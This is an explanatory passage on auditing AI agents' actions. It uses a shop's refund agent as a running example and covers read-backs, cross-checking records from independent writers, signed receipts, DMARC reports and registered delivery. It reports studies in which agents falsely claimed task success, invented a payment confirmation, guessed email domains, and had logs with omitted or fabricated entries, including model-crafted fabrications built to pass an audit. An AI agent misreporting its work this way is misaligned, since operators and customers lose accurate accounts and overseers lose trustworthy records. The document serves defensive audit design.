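The last row is zero by definition. The second row shows that relying on acknowledgements is dangerous, because a check based on successful calls and a healthy service would have passed 84% of the delayed copies. The model that judged transcripts almost never made this error, but it failed to accept 20 of the 33 successful copies and all 40 successful deletions.

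A single read-back worked well for copies but passed 9 of the 16 failed deletions. Orzechowski and colleagues do not break down those nine cases. To confirm a copy, a program has to find the right number of bytes at one site, whereas confirming a deletion requires finding that the file's path is gone and that no site still holds any of its data. A read that finds the path gone could therefore pass while some data remains. Late reports could also explain some of the errors, if the data disappeared after the deadline but before the agent reported.

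The shop would have the same difficulty if the customer asked it to erase her address, which might be gone from the ticket system but still be in the warehouse's database. *Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that disabled its whole email program to protect a secret, without properly checking that the information was gone. The disabled program, like a missing path, would have been poor evidence that the secret had been deleted.

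Agents can also read the wrong thing. In the ordinary copying task, agents falsely reported success 21 times, 20 of them after a read-back. In six of those 20 cases, the agent found nothing at the target site and reported success anyway. In five, it checked the transfer job's status instead of the file, and in four, it read the size of the whole folder. In the other five, the file arrived after the deadline.

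In a further comparison, giving the agents the exact target, condition and deadline reduced the failures from 23 to 8, but the agents still reported success in six of those eight. It is therefore safer to have other software perform the read-back, using a condition someone wrote before the agent started.

Orzechowski and colleagues tried this by having the separate program report completion only after it had observed the required state. Of 112 copying trials, 109 were confirmed complete, and later checks contradicted none of them. The other three ended as "unverified". If a copy arrived late, the record kept both the missed deadline and the eventual success. For the two models with billing data, this raised model costs by 5% to 17%. The study covers only one service and two tasks, and its program could read every storage site. The shop can't read a customer's bank or mailbox this way, so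 it has to ask their operators or wait for a signal.

### When several signals repeat one claim

Agreement between signals is useful only if they have separate origins. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes an agent that was booking a flight on a test website. It clicked "Pay" and claimed to see a payment confirmation that its tools had not returned. It then created two calendar events with flight details and the status "confirmed". A reviewer would find that the agent's report matched the calendar, but both came from the same unsupported claim.

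The shop could make a similar mistake even if the agent says nothing false. On 5 December the payment service reports that R-52 has succeeded. If the shop copies that status into an order update and the accounting service books the refund because of it, the shop will have three signals that all come from one source. Each entry in the change record should therefore name the organization that first produced the evidence.

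As in Li's tests, an agent's own completion report is especially weak evidence that a task succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that among agents that explicitly announced completion, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures in a set of everyday app tasks. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tested agents that control robots, two agents claimed completion in 82.1% and 70.9% of the tasks they failed.

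A report can also be accurate but leave out too much. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models about the state of coding tasks. The models answered 92.7% of the questions correctly from the full record of the agent's work, but only 52.0% from the agent's reports. The shop should therefore keep the original log even after the agent has written a clear summary.

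### What silence shows

If Postbox didn't support success notices, a bounce would be the only signal the shop could expect about the email, and its only evidence of delivery would be that no bounce had arrived.

The strength of that evidence depends on two numbers. Let f be the share of messages that fail, and r the chance that a failure leads to a bounce that reaches the shop. If there are no false failure notices, then

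P(delivered given no bounce) = (1 − f) / ((1 − f) + f(1 − r))

The probability that a message without a bounce arrived is the share of messages that arrive, divided by the sum of that share and the share that fail without a bounce. If 5% of messages fail (f) and 80% of those failures produce a bounce (r), then out of 1,000 messages 950 arrive, 40 bounce and 10 disappear. Of the 960 without a bounce, 950 arrived, which is 99.0%.

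If the agent guessed the address, f might be 60%. Then, of 1,000 messages, 400 arrive, 480 bounce and 120 disappear, so a message that doesn't bounce has only a 76.9% chance of having arrived. The lack of a bounce is much less reassuring here because a guessed address is less likely to work.

| Address | Failure rate, f | Chance of a bounce, r | Delivered, before any evidence | Delivered, given no bounce |
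|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the customer record | 5% | 80% | 95% | 99.0% |
| Guessed | 60% | 80% | 40% | 76.9% |
| From the customer record | 5% | 0% | 95% | 95% |
| Guessed | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

In the last two rows, r is zero and silence adds no evidence. This happens if the shop has mistyped its return address, or if Postbox secretly forwards the email and receives the later bounce itself. The same applies to a webhook if the warehouse's server returns a 200 and then loses the notice in a crash.

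Agents sometimes guess email addresses. Baek and colleagues asked agents to email new employees. Instead of looking up an address at angsanacapital.com, agents used the domain angsana.com six times and two other invented domains once each. In the AI Village case that Tekofsky describes, only a few dozen of about 300 emails reached a person. If the number was 36, 88% of the emails failed to arrive. Even if 80% of those failures produced a bounce, an email from that batch with no bounce had only a 40.5% chance of having arrived.

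A guessed address can also lower r, because it may belong to a stranger whose server accepts the message. If r falls to 40% while f stays at 60%, a message that doesn't bounce has only a 52.6% chance of having been delivered correctly. An agent's record should therefore show where each address came from.

The value of r also depends on how long the shop has waited. Twilio's *Bounced email messages* notes that a bounce can arrive minutes or hours after the recipient's system accepted the message. If a message doesn't get through at first, Twilio keeps trying for up to 72 hours. Suppose half of the bounces that eventually reach the shop arrive within an hour. Then r is 40% after one hour and, with f at 5%, the chance of delivery is 96.9% instead of 99.0%.

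The shop can estimate r by emailing addresses it knows don't exist and counting the bounces. This tests whether bounces reach the shop, but it can't measure other failures, such as a spam filter discarding a confirmation.

### The lamp record at three points

Postbox did send a success notice for the lamp customer's email, so the shop doesn't have to rely on silence there. The shop can now combine its evidence into a record with five entries. "Writer" means the organization whose system produced the evidence. At 10:01 on 5 December, about a minute after the agent started, the record looks like this:

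| Claim | Rung reached | Writer | Time | End of waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund R-52 of 80 euros exists and is pending | Request accepted | Payment service | 10:00:04 | Not yet known |
| Postbox delivered the confirmation to customer@postbox.example | Delivered | Postbox | 10:00:41 | Ended with this notice |
| Ticket T-18 is closed | Inside the boundary | Ticket system | 10:00:13 | None, since staff can reopen it |
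| The warehouse's server accepted notice E-77 | Message handed over | Ticket system | 10:00:14 | None set, so the shop will ask on 12 December |
| Two attempts to notify the accounting service got no success reply, booking unknown | Request accepted | Ticket system | 10:00:29 | 6 December, after the attempt at 13:35:29 |

For the email, this is two rungs higher than the agent's log reached alone. A day later, at 10:01 on 6 December, two entries have changed:

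| Claim | Rung reached | Writer | Time | End of waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The payment service reports that R-52 succeeded, credit unconfirmed | Message handed over | Payment service | 5 December, 15:40 | 6 January |
| Seven attempts to notify the accounting service got no success reply, booking unknown | Request accepted | Ticket system | 6 December, 03:35:29 | 6 December, after the attempt at 13:35:29 |

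If the customer writes to the shop that Sunday, a colleague can tell her that the refund is on its way, but not that she has it.

The accounting service recovers on 7 December, finds the closed ticket by polling and books the refund. On 8 December the warehouse sends a webhook that quotes T-18 and reports the lamp back in stock. The shop asks the accounting service for its ledger entry on 9 December, and on 17 December the refund fails. By 10:01 on 19 December, the current entries are:

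| Claim | Rung reached | Writer | Time | End of waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-52 failed, and the shop still owes the customer 80 euros | None, after an earlier report of success | Payment service | 17 December | Ended for R-52, but she can dispute the original payment until 20 March |
| Postbox delivered the confirmation, which wrongly describes the refund as complete | Delivered | Postbox | 5 December, 10:00:41 | Ended with this notice |
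| A colleague reopened ticket T-18 | Inside the boundary | Ticket system | 17 December | None, since staff can close it again |
| The lamp is back in stock | Acted on | Warehouse | 8 December | None set |
| The accounting service booked the refund once, and must now reverse it | Acted on | Accounting service | Booked 7 December, read 9 December | Open until the ledger shows the reversal |

The earlier entries remain in the record under the current ones. The combined record also shows that the shop now has both the lamp and the customer's 80 euros, a fact that neither the warehouse nor the payment service reported. Because the shop read the ledger before asking for a reversal, it knows there is a booking to reverse.

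The email entry is accurate, but the customer has never seen the message because Postbox forwarded it to a full account. If the shop emails a correction to the same address, it may receive another "delivered" notice for a message she can't read. The shop should ask her to reply, and phone her if she doesn't.

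## Who wrote the evidence, and what it leaves out

The shop built its record of the lamp refund by starting from the agent's log and looking for signals about the three calls listed there. Suppose the agent had made a fourth call at 10:00:20, a 25-euro goodwill refund to a different customer, and its software had failed to log it. The shop would not have known to look for that refund, but the payment service's own list of refunds would still include it. The payment service is therefore a second writer, meaning a party outside the control of the agent and its software that keeps its own record of the same actions.

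### Records with one writer

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls and writes its log. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the harness itself wrote, in one case with a checksum. A language model read each framework's source code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard.

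Logs are usually protected with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. Each entry in the chain contains the hash of the entry before it, so editing an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding agent aider and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified on all 28 records because each entry was already false when the harness computed its hash.

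Records also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three at once, the harness rejects them all and tells the model to send only one. The saved record omits both the calls and the rejection. In one set of 28 SWE-agent runs, 19 records lacked tool calls the model had made, either for this reason or because the harness had rejected a call's arguments. What remains in such a record is accurate, but a reader can't tell from it that anything is missing.

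Careful reading doesn't reliably show whether a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues showed three language models 115 original records and 115 copies with one alteration each. Two of the models recognised 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% and 20% of the originals. The third recognised 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals. Three people judged each altered copy, and a majority recognised the alteration in 37% of cases. The models were much better at identifying the software fault the agent had been working on, and the best did so in 91% of runs. A record can therefore help people understand a run even if it is weak evidence that the run happened as described.

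### A ledger outside the harness

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, whatever its own logs contain. Dai and colleagues placed a recorder at each of these two points. One logged every request to the model and every reply. The other logged the programs that ran and the files that changed in the sandbox, the isolated computer on which the agent worked. The harness could not write to these records, and in the strictest test it could reach the model only through the first recorder.

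Software then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Any ledger entry missing from the record was an omission, and anything found only in the record was a fabrication or a rewrite. A short list of exemptions covered text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

For the strictest test, the researchers fixed all these rules before doing 84 runs of three harnesses on coding tasks. They then altered 66 copies of the resulting records, and the comparison caught 64 of the alterations. The check for fabrications flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped calls. An earlier test on five harnesses caught 109 of 115 alterations, but its false alarms are harder to judge. With the exemptions named in advance, the check flagged 37 of 115 clean records. The number fell to one only after the researchers extended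 the list of exemptions, partly in response to those same records.

They also gave a model the rules and asked it to add fabrications that would pass. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded. A one-line fix let each ledger item support only one item in the record, and the revised check caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

The two recorders detect different kinds of false output. In 14 runs, the researchers arranged for any failing test result to read as a pass before it reached the model or the record. The model-side recorder stored the false result because that was what the model had received. The sandbox-side recorder had logged the test program's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to alter.

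Dai and colleagues put their ledger's recorders at the model and the sandbox, not at any third party. If the shop had such a ledger, it would show the fourth call, because the model's request for the goodwill refund would have passed through the recorder at the model. It would not show whether the payment service's database contains the refund or whether the customer got the money.

The operator also runs the ledger, so an auditor has to trust the operator not to rewrite it. Dai and colleagues could check the ledger against the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the strictest test, and every copy matched. An operator who runs a model on its own machines would have no outside copy to check against.

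### Three verdicts on a claim

Comparing two records settles a question only if somebody has stated the question precisely. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, require four things before an auditor looks at any evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. For a claim that every action followed a policy, the rule allows three verdicts:

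- "contradicted", if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy;
- "supported", if they show that the evidence captured every action and that each one followed the policy;
- "undecidable" in all other cases, in which the auditor names the missing record.

Suppose the shop claims that its agent never refunded more than 100 euros at a time in December. Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's own log can't support such a claim. Their model assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of their log but never invent any, and that independent writers record accurately. A decision rule is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

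The "same records" lemma concerns two possible histories that leave identical records. If a claim is true in one history and false in the other, a sound rule must return "undecidable". The rule reads the same records in both cases, so it returns the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the history where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other.

In one possible history, the shop's agent made only the refunds in its log. In another, it also refunded 250 euros, but its software didn't log that call. The log is the same in both, so no sound rule that uses only the log can return "supported". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signature would verify in both histories. A reviewer can tell them apart using the payment service's list, which includes the 250-euro refund only in the second.

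Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. One 250-euro refund by the agent in the payment service's list contradicts the shop's claim that the agent made no refunds over the limit, even if many other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires records that would show any refund over the limit. If the agent could also send refunds through a second payment service, a complete list from the first would not be enough.

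Some violations are omissions, such as acting without a manager's approval. Even contradicting a claim of compliance then requires one complete record, the one that should contain the approval.

### Four emails and three log entries

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the verdicts with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm states that a person approves every external email. The audited claim is narrower. Every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 must fall within an approval that a person gave beforehand, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes one log, an authorization server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records every external email that passes through it.

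| Email | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records agree on the recipient and the attachment | Follows the policy |
| tx-23 | The gateway delivered it, and the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log holds no approval | Breaks the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no approval, and the server has lost its log for that hour | Undecidable |
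| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry for it | Undecidable |

The agent's log is signed and hash-chained and passes verification, but it contains three emails where the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its software didn't log, the log entry may have been lost, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record shows that the email was sent, but not who sent it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway record which program sent each message.

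The shop has the same problem if its agent and staff share one login to the payment service. The list would contain the 25-euro goodwill refund, but a colleague might have made it. A separate login for the agent would remove most of this doubt.

Who wrote the record matters for approvals too. Somebody seems to have clicked "confirm" for email tx-23, but the only evidence is an entry written by the agent's own interface. Even a proper approval from the authorization server would not show what the person understood when giving it.

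### Receipts signed on the agent's own side

A signed receipt is a statement with a digital signature that others can check. Its value as evidence depends largely on who holds the signing key, and in the simplest designs the agent's own side holds it. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, proposes one receipt per action. Each receipt contains the action, its details, whether it succeeded, the time and the hash of the previous receipt. Software running next to the agent signs the receipt with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the whole log offline.

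Sahu is frank about what such a log can't show. If the shop had three receipts for the lamp, for the refund, the email and the ticket, the check would respond to tampering as follows:

| What somebody does | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|
| Changes 80 euros to 60 in the first receipt | Yes, the signature no longer matches |
| Deletes the second receipt | Yes, the third contains its hash |
| Deletes the third receipt | No, the first two still form a valid chain |
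| Never creates a receipt for a fourth call | No |
| Uses the private key to sign a false history | No |

The times also come only from the signer's own clock. Nobody can detect deletions from the end of the log unless the signer has left a record with an outsider. For example, the shop could send its accountant the number of receipts and the latest hash every night. The accountant could then tell if somebody later removed the last few receipts, but not if the software had never created one.

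Sahu lists several competing drafts. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, take a broader approach in which the user's software, the agent and each outside service write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. They state that an agent's records of itself can be useful but can't, on their own, give a third party proof that the agent's side is unable to deny. In their design, the service records the request as it received it, not as the agent reported it. The shop would then also have records written by the payment service and the warehouse, but only if those companies agreed to take part. Both documents are proposals by individuals, and such drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews or replaces them.

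### Integrity and coverage

Signing logs is still worthwhile. Without signatures, the shop could alter the entry for a November payment without detection when the customer disputes it in March. With a signed chain and a nightly deposit, it would have to falsify the entry on the day of the payment, before knowing which entries would matter. Signing also needs no cooperation from banks or mail servers. Sahu leaves outside services out of the required checks because some operators work on networks with no outside connection.

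Zhao and colleagues reply that a log can't reveal events that never entered it. An omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor the hash that an outsider holds, so the log still passes verification. They also reject the argument that complying with Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is enough. The article requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

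Both arguments are sound because they concern different properties. Signatures protect integrity by showing whether anyone has changed the entries since they were signed, but they can't ensure coverage, meaning that every action was logged. A signed log is good evidence of what was recorded about refund R-52 on 5 December. The signatures don't help an auditor find out whether the agent made any other refunds that day, even if the shop is completely honest. SWE-agent's missing calls came from ordinary software behaviour, and those incomplete records could still have been validly signed.

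### Receipts from the software that runs the tools

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, uses signed receipts to detect when a model misreports what its tools returned. The software that runs the tools creates a receipt for each call, with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and selected facts. The model never has the signing key. When the model writes its answer, the software compares each factual statement with the receipts.

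Basu tested this on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages, of which 1,200 contained planted errors. The method caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and took less than 15 milliseconds per answer. It should work well against errors like the flight-booking agent's claim to see a payment confirmation that no tool had returned.

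The receipts cover only what the tool returned. For the lamp, they would show that the refund tool replied "pending". A receipt is still valid if the tool returns wrong data. The receipts protect the shop against false claims by its model, but they don't protect an auditor against forgery by the shop, because the shop's software holds the key. The signature also uses a shared secret, as many webhook signatures do, so anyone able to check a receipt could also forge one.

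### Receipts signed by the recipient

A receipt is much stronger evidence if the recipient signs it with a private key that the sender doesn't have. Companies can do this with AS2, a protocol for exchanging orders, invoices and similar documents over HTTP. Moberg and Drummond (2005), in *MIME-Based Secure Peer-to-Peer Business Data Interchange Using HTTP*, define its receipts. If the shop sent its return notice to the warehouse this way, the exchange would work as follows:

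1. The shop signs the notice and asks for a signed receipt. It keeps a copy of the notice, its message identifier and its digest, another name for a hash.
2. The warehouse's software checks the signature and computes the digest of what it received.
3. It returns a receipt containing the message identifier and the digest, signed with the warehouse's private key.
4. The shop checks the signature and compares the digest with its own.

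If the digests match, the warehouse can't easily deny that it received exactly that notice. The status code in a webhook delivery log doesn't prevent such a denial, because the ticket system writes the log and the warehouse never signs the code.

AS2 receipts use the same format as the read receipts that a customer can refuse to send, but AS2 software must return a signed receipt when asked, even if it found an error in the message, and must not let its user turn this off. The HTTP reply should still carry a success code when the receipt inside it reports an error, so a sender that stored only the code would record a success.

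Like other acknowledgements, an AS2 receipt is evidence that the message arrived, not of what the recipient did with it. Moberg and Drummond's sample receipt includes the comment that it is "not a guarantee that the message has been completely processed or understood". For the warehouse, the receipt supports only the second rung of the ladder, "message handed over", but it is far better proof of that step than usual.

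The receipt also loses most of its value if the shop deletes its copy of the notice, because nobody can then show which text the digest came from. Moberg and Drummond recommended SHA-1, a hash function now considered weak. *AS2 Specification Modernization* (Petta, 2026), a draft replacement for the standard, requires support for the stronger SHA-256 and otherwise changes the receipts little.

### Why a fair exchange needs a third party

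The warehouse could still break the rules by reading the notice and then not sending a receipt. If the warehouse had to sign the receipt first, the shop could take it and never send the notice.

No protocol between the two companies alone can guarantee that either both get what they want or neither does. The shop wants a usable receipt and the warehouse wants a readable notice, and at the start neither has what it wants. Each message over the network gives new information only to the company that receives it, so the same message can't complete the exchange for both. One company gets what it wants first, and it can then stop before the other does.

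This is known as the fair-exchange problem. Unlike the two generals problem, it remains even if every message arrives, because a partner may cheat. Two companies can reduce the advantage either might gain by exchanging their items in many small pieces, but they can't remove it. A trusted third party can remove it by collecting the notice and the signed receipt, then releasing both. In some designs the third party steps in only when one side complains, but both sides still need one they trust.

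European law provides for such a third party in registered electronic delivery, a digital counterpart of registered post. The EU's rules on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, distinguish ordinary services from "qualified" ones. Under *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), a qualified service must, among other things, identify the sender with a high level of confidence and identify the addressee before delivery. In September 2025 the European Commission adopted another regulation on technical standards for these services.

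The benefit is mainly legal. The European Commission's *Legal effect of an electronic registered delivery service* quotes Article 43, under which a court can't reject evidence from any registered delivery service merely because it is electronic. For a qualified service, the law also presumes that the data are intact, that the identified sender sent them, that the identified addressee received them and that the recorded times are accurate. Anyone who disputes these points has to bring evidence against them.

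For an 80-euro refund this would be excessive, since the customer would have to identify herself to the service to receive one email. It might suit an agent that cancels a contract before a deadline. The presumption covers sending and receipt, but not whether the recipient read the message or whether the message was true. If the shop had sent the lamp confirmation this way, it would have strong evidence that the customer received it, but what it said about her refund would still have been wrong.

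### Counting emails with DMARC reports

The shop may already have records of its email written by other parties. DMARC lets a domain's owner tell mail servers what to do with messages that falsely use the domain's name, and ask them for regular reports on the messages they receive under that name. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports that a revised version of DMARC became an official internet standards document on 20 May 2026.

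Brotman (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) Aggregate Reporting*, defines these reports. Each usually covers one day in UTC. It lists the IP addresses that sent mail under the domain, with the number of messages from each and whether they passed checks on their origin. The counts include messages that another filter later blocked. Different "From" domains get separate entries, so the shop could make its agent's emails easy to count by having it send them from agent.shop.example. For 5 December it might find the following:

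| Record | Sent through | Emails from agent.shop.example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's log, for Postbox addresses | The shop's mail service | 41 |
| Postbox's report | The shop's mail service | 42 |
| Newmail's report | Postbox | 1 |

Postbox received one email more than the agent's log contains. The agent may have sent an email that its software didn't log, the mail service may have sent one message twice after a lost reply, or a colleague may have sent an email from the same domain. The reports contain no individual addresses, message identifiers or text, so the shop can't tell which email is the extra one. It should ask its mail service for a full list.

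The last row is unexpected because the shop has never written to Newmail. Postbox forwarded the lamp confirmation with a new return address, so Newmail's bounce didn't reach the shop. DMARC uses the visible "From" address, which stayed the same, so the forwarded copy appears in Newmail's report. From that report, the shop can tell that somebody's mail goes to Newmail, but not whose mail it is or that the account is full.

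Matching totals would be weaker evidence than they seem. If one logged email never arrived and one unlogged email did, the errors would cancel out and both totals would still be 41. The reports also omit any email the agent sent from another domain, such as from a free account it had opened, and any email received by servers that send no reports. Brotman warns that attackers can forge reports, although genuine ones must pass DMARC's checks. He also strongly discourages mail servers from reporting whether a message went to the inbox or to spam, because spammers could use that information.

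### What a second record costs

DMARC reports raise few privacy concerns because they leave out the details that would identify an email. Second records that are more useful contain more information about people. A ledger like Dai and colleagues' stores every request to the model, which for a support agent would include customers' complaints, names and addresses. In their strictest test, the ledger also needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked, and took up 2.78 times as much in the form they kept it.

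Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second record keep only the fields needed for the decision, with limits on who can read it and for how long. To check the 100-euro limit, an auditor needs each refund's identifier, amount, time and login, but not the customer's name or what was wrong with the lamp. This record holds much less data, but that limits what can be checked later. For example, the shop couldn't use it to find out whether the agent had refunded the right people.

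Sahu advises storing digests instead of content, partly because receipts go to outside auditors and last longer than ordinary logs. Digests protect long texts well, but people can guess short values. There are only 10,000 possible amounts from 1 cent to 100 euros, so anyone could compute all their digests and find the match within a second. To prevent this, the shop would need to add a secret random value to each amount before computing the digest.

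Removing an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering. In another draft, *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) proposes replacing a deleted entry's content with a marker that keeps the chain connected, so that operators can comply with European erasure requests. Nobody could then recompute the original entry's hash, so a reader would have to trust that the deletion was legitimate.

Comparing two records also requires that both still exist. The shop could compare its agent's log with the payment service's list every night, save the differences and delete the detailed copies. It would then hold little personal data, but nobody could repeat the comparison if a customer later challenged the result. The shop has good reason to keep both records of a payment until the deadline for disputing it has passed. For the lamp, that deadline is 20 March.
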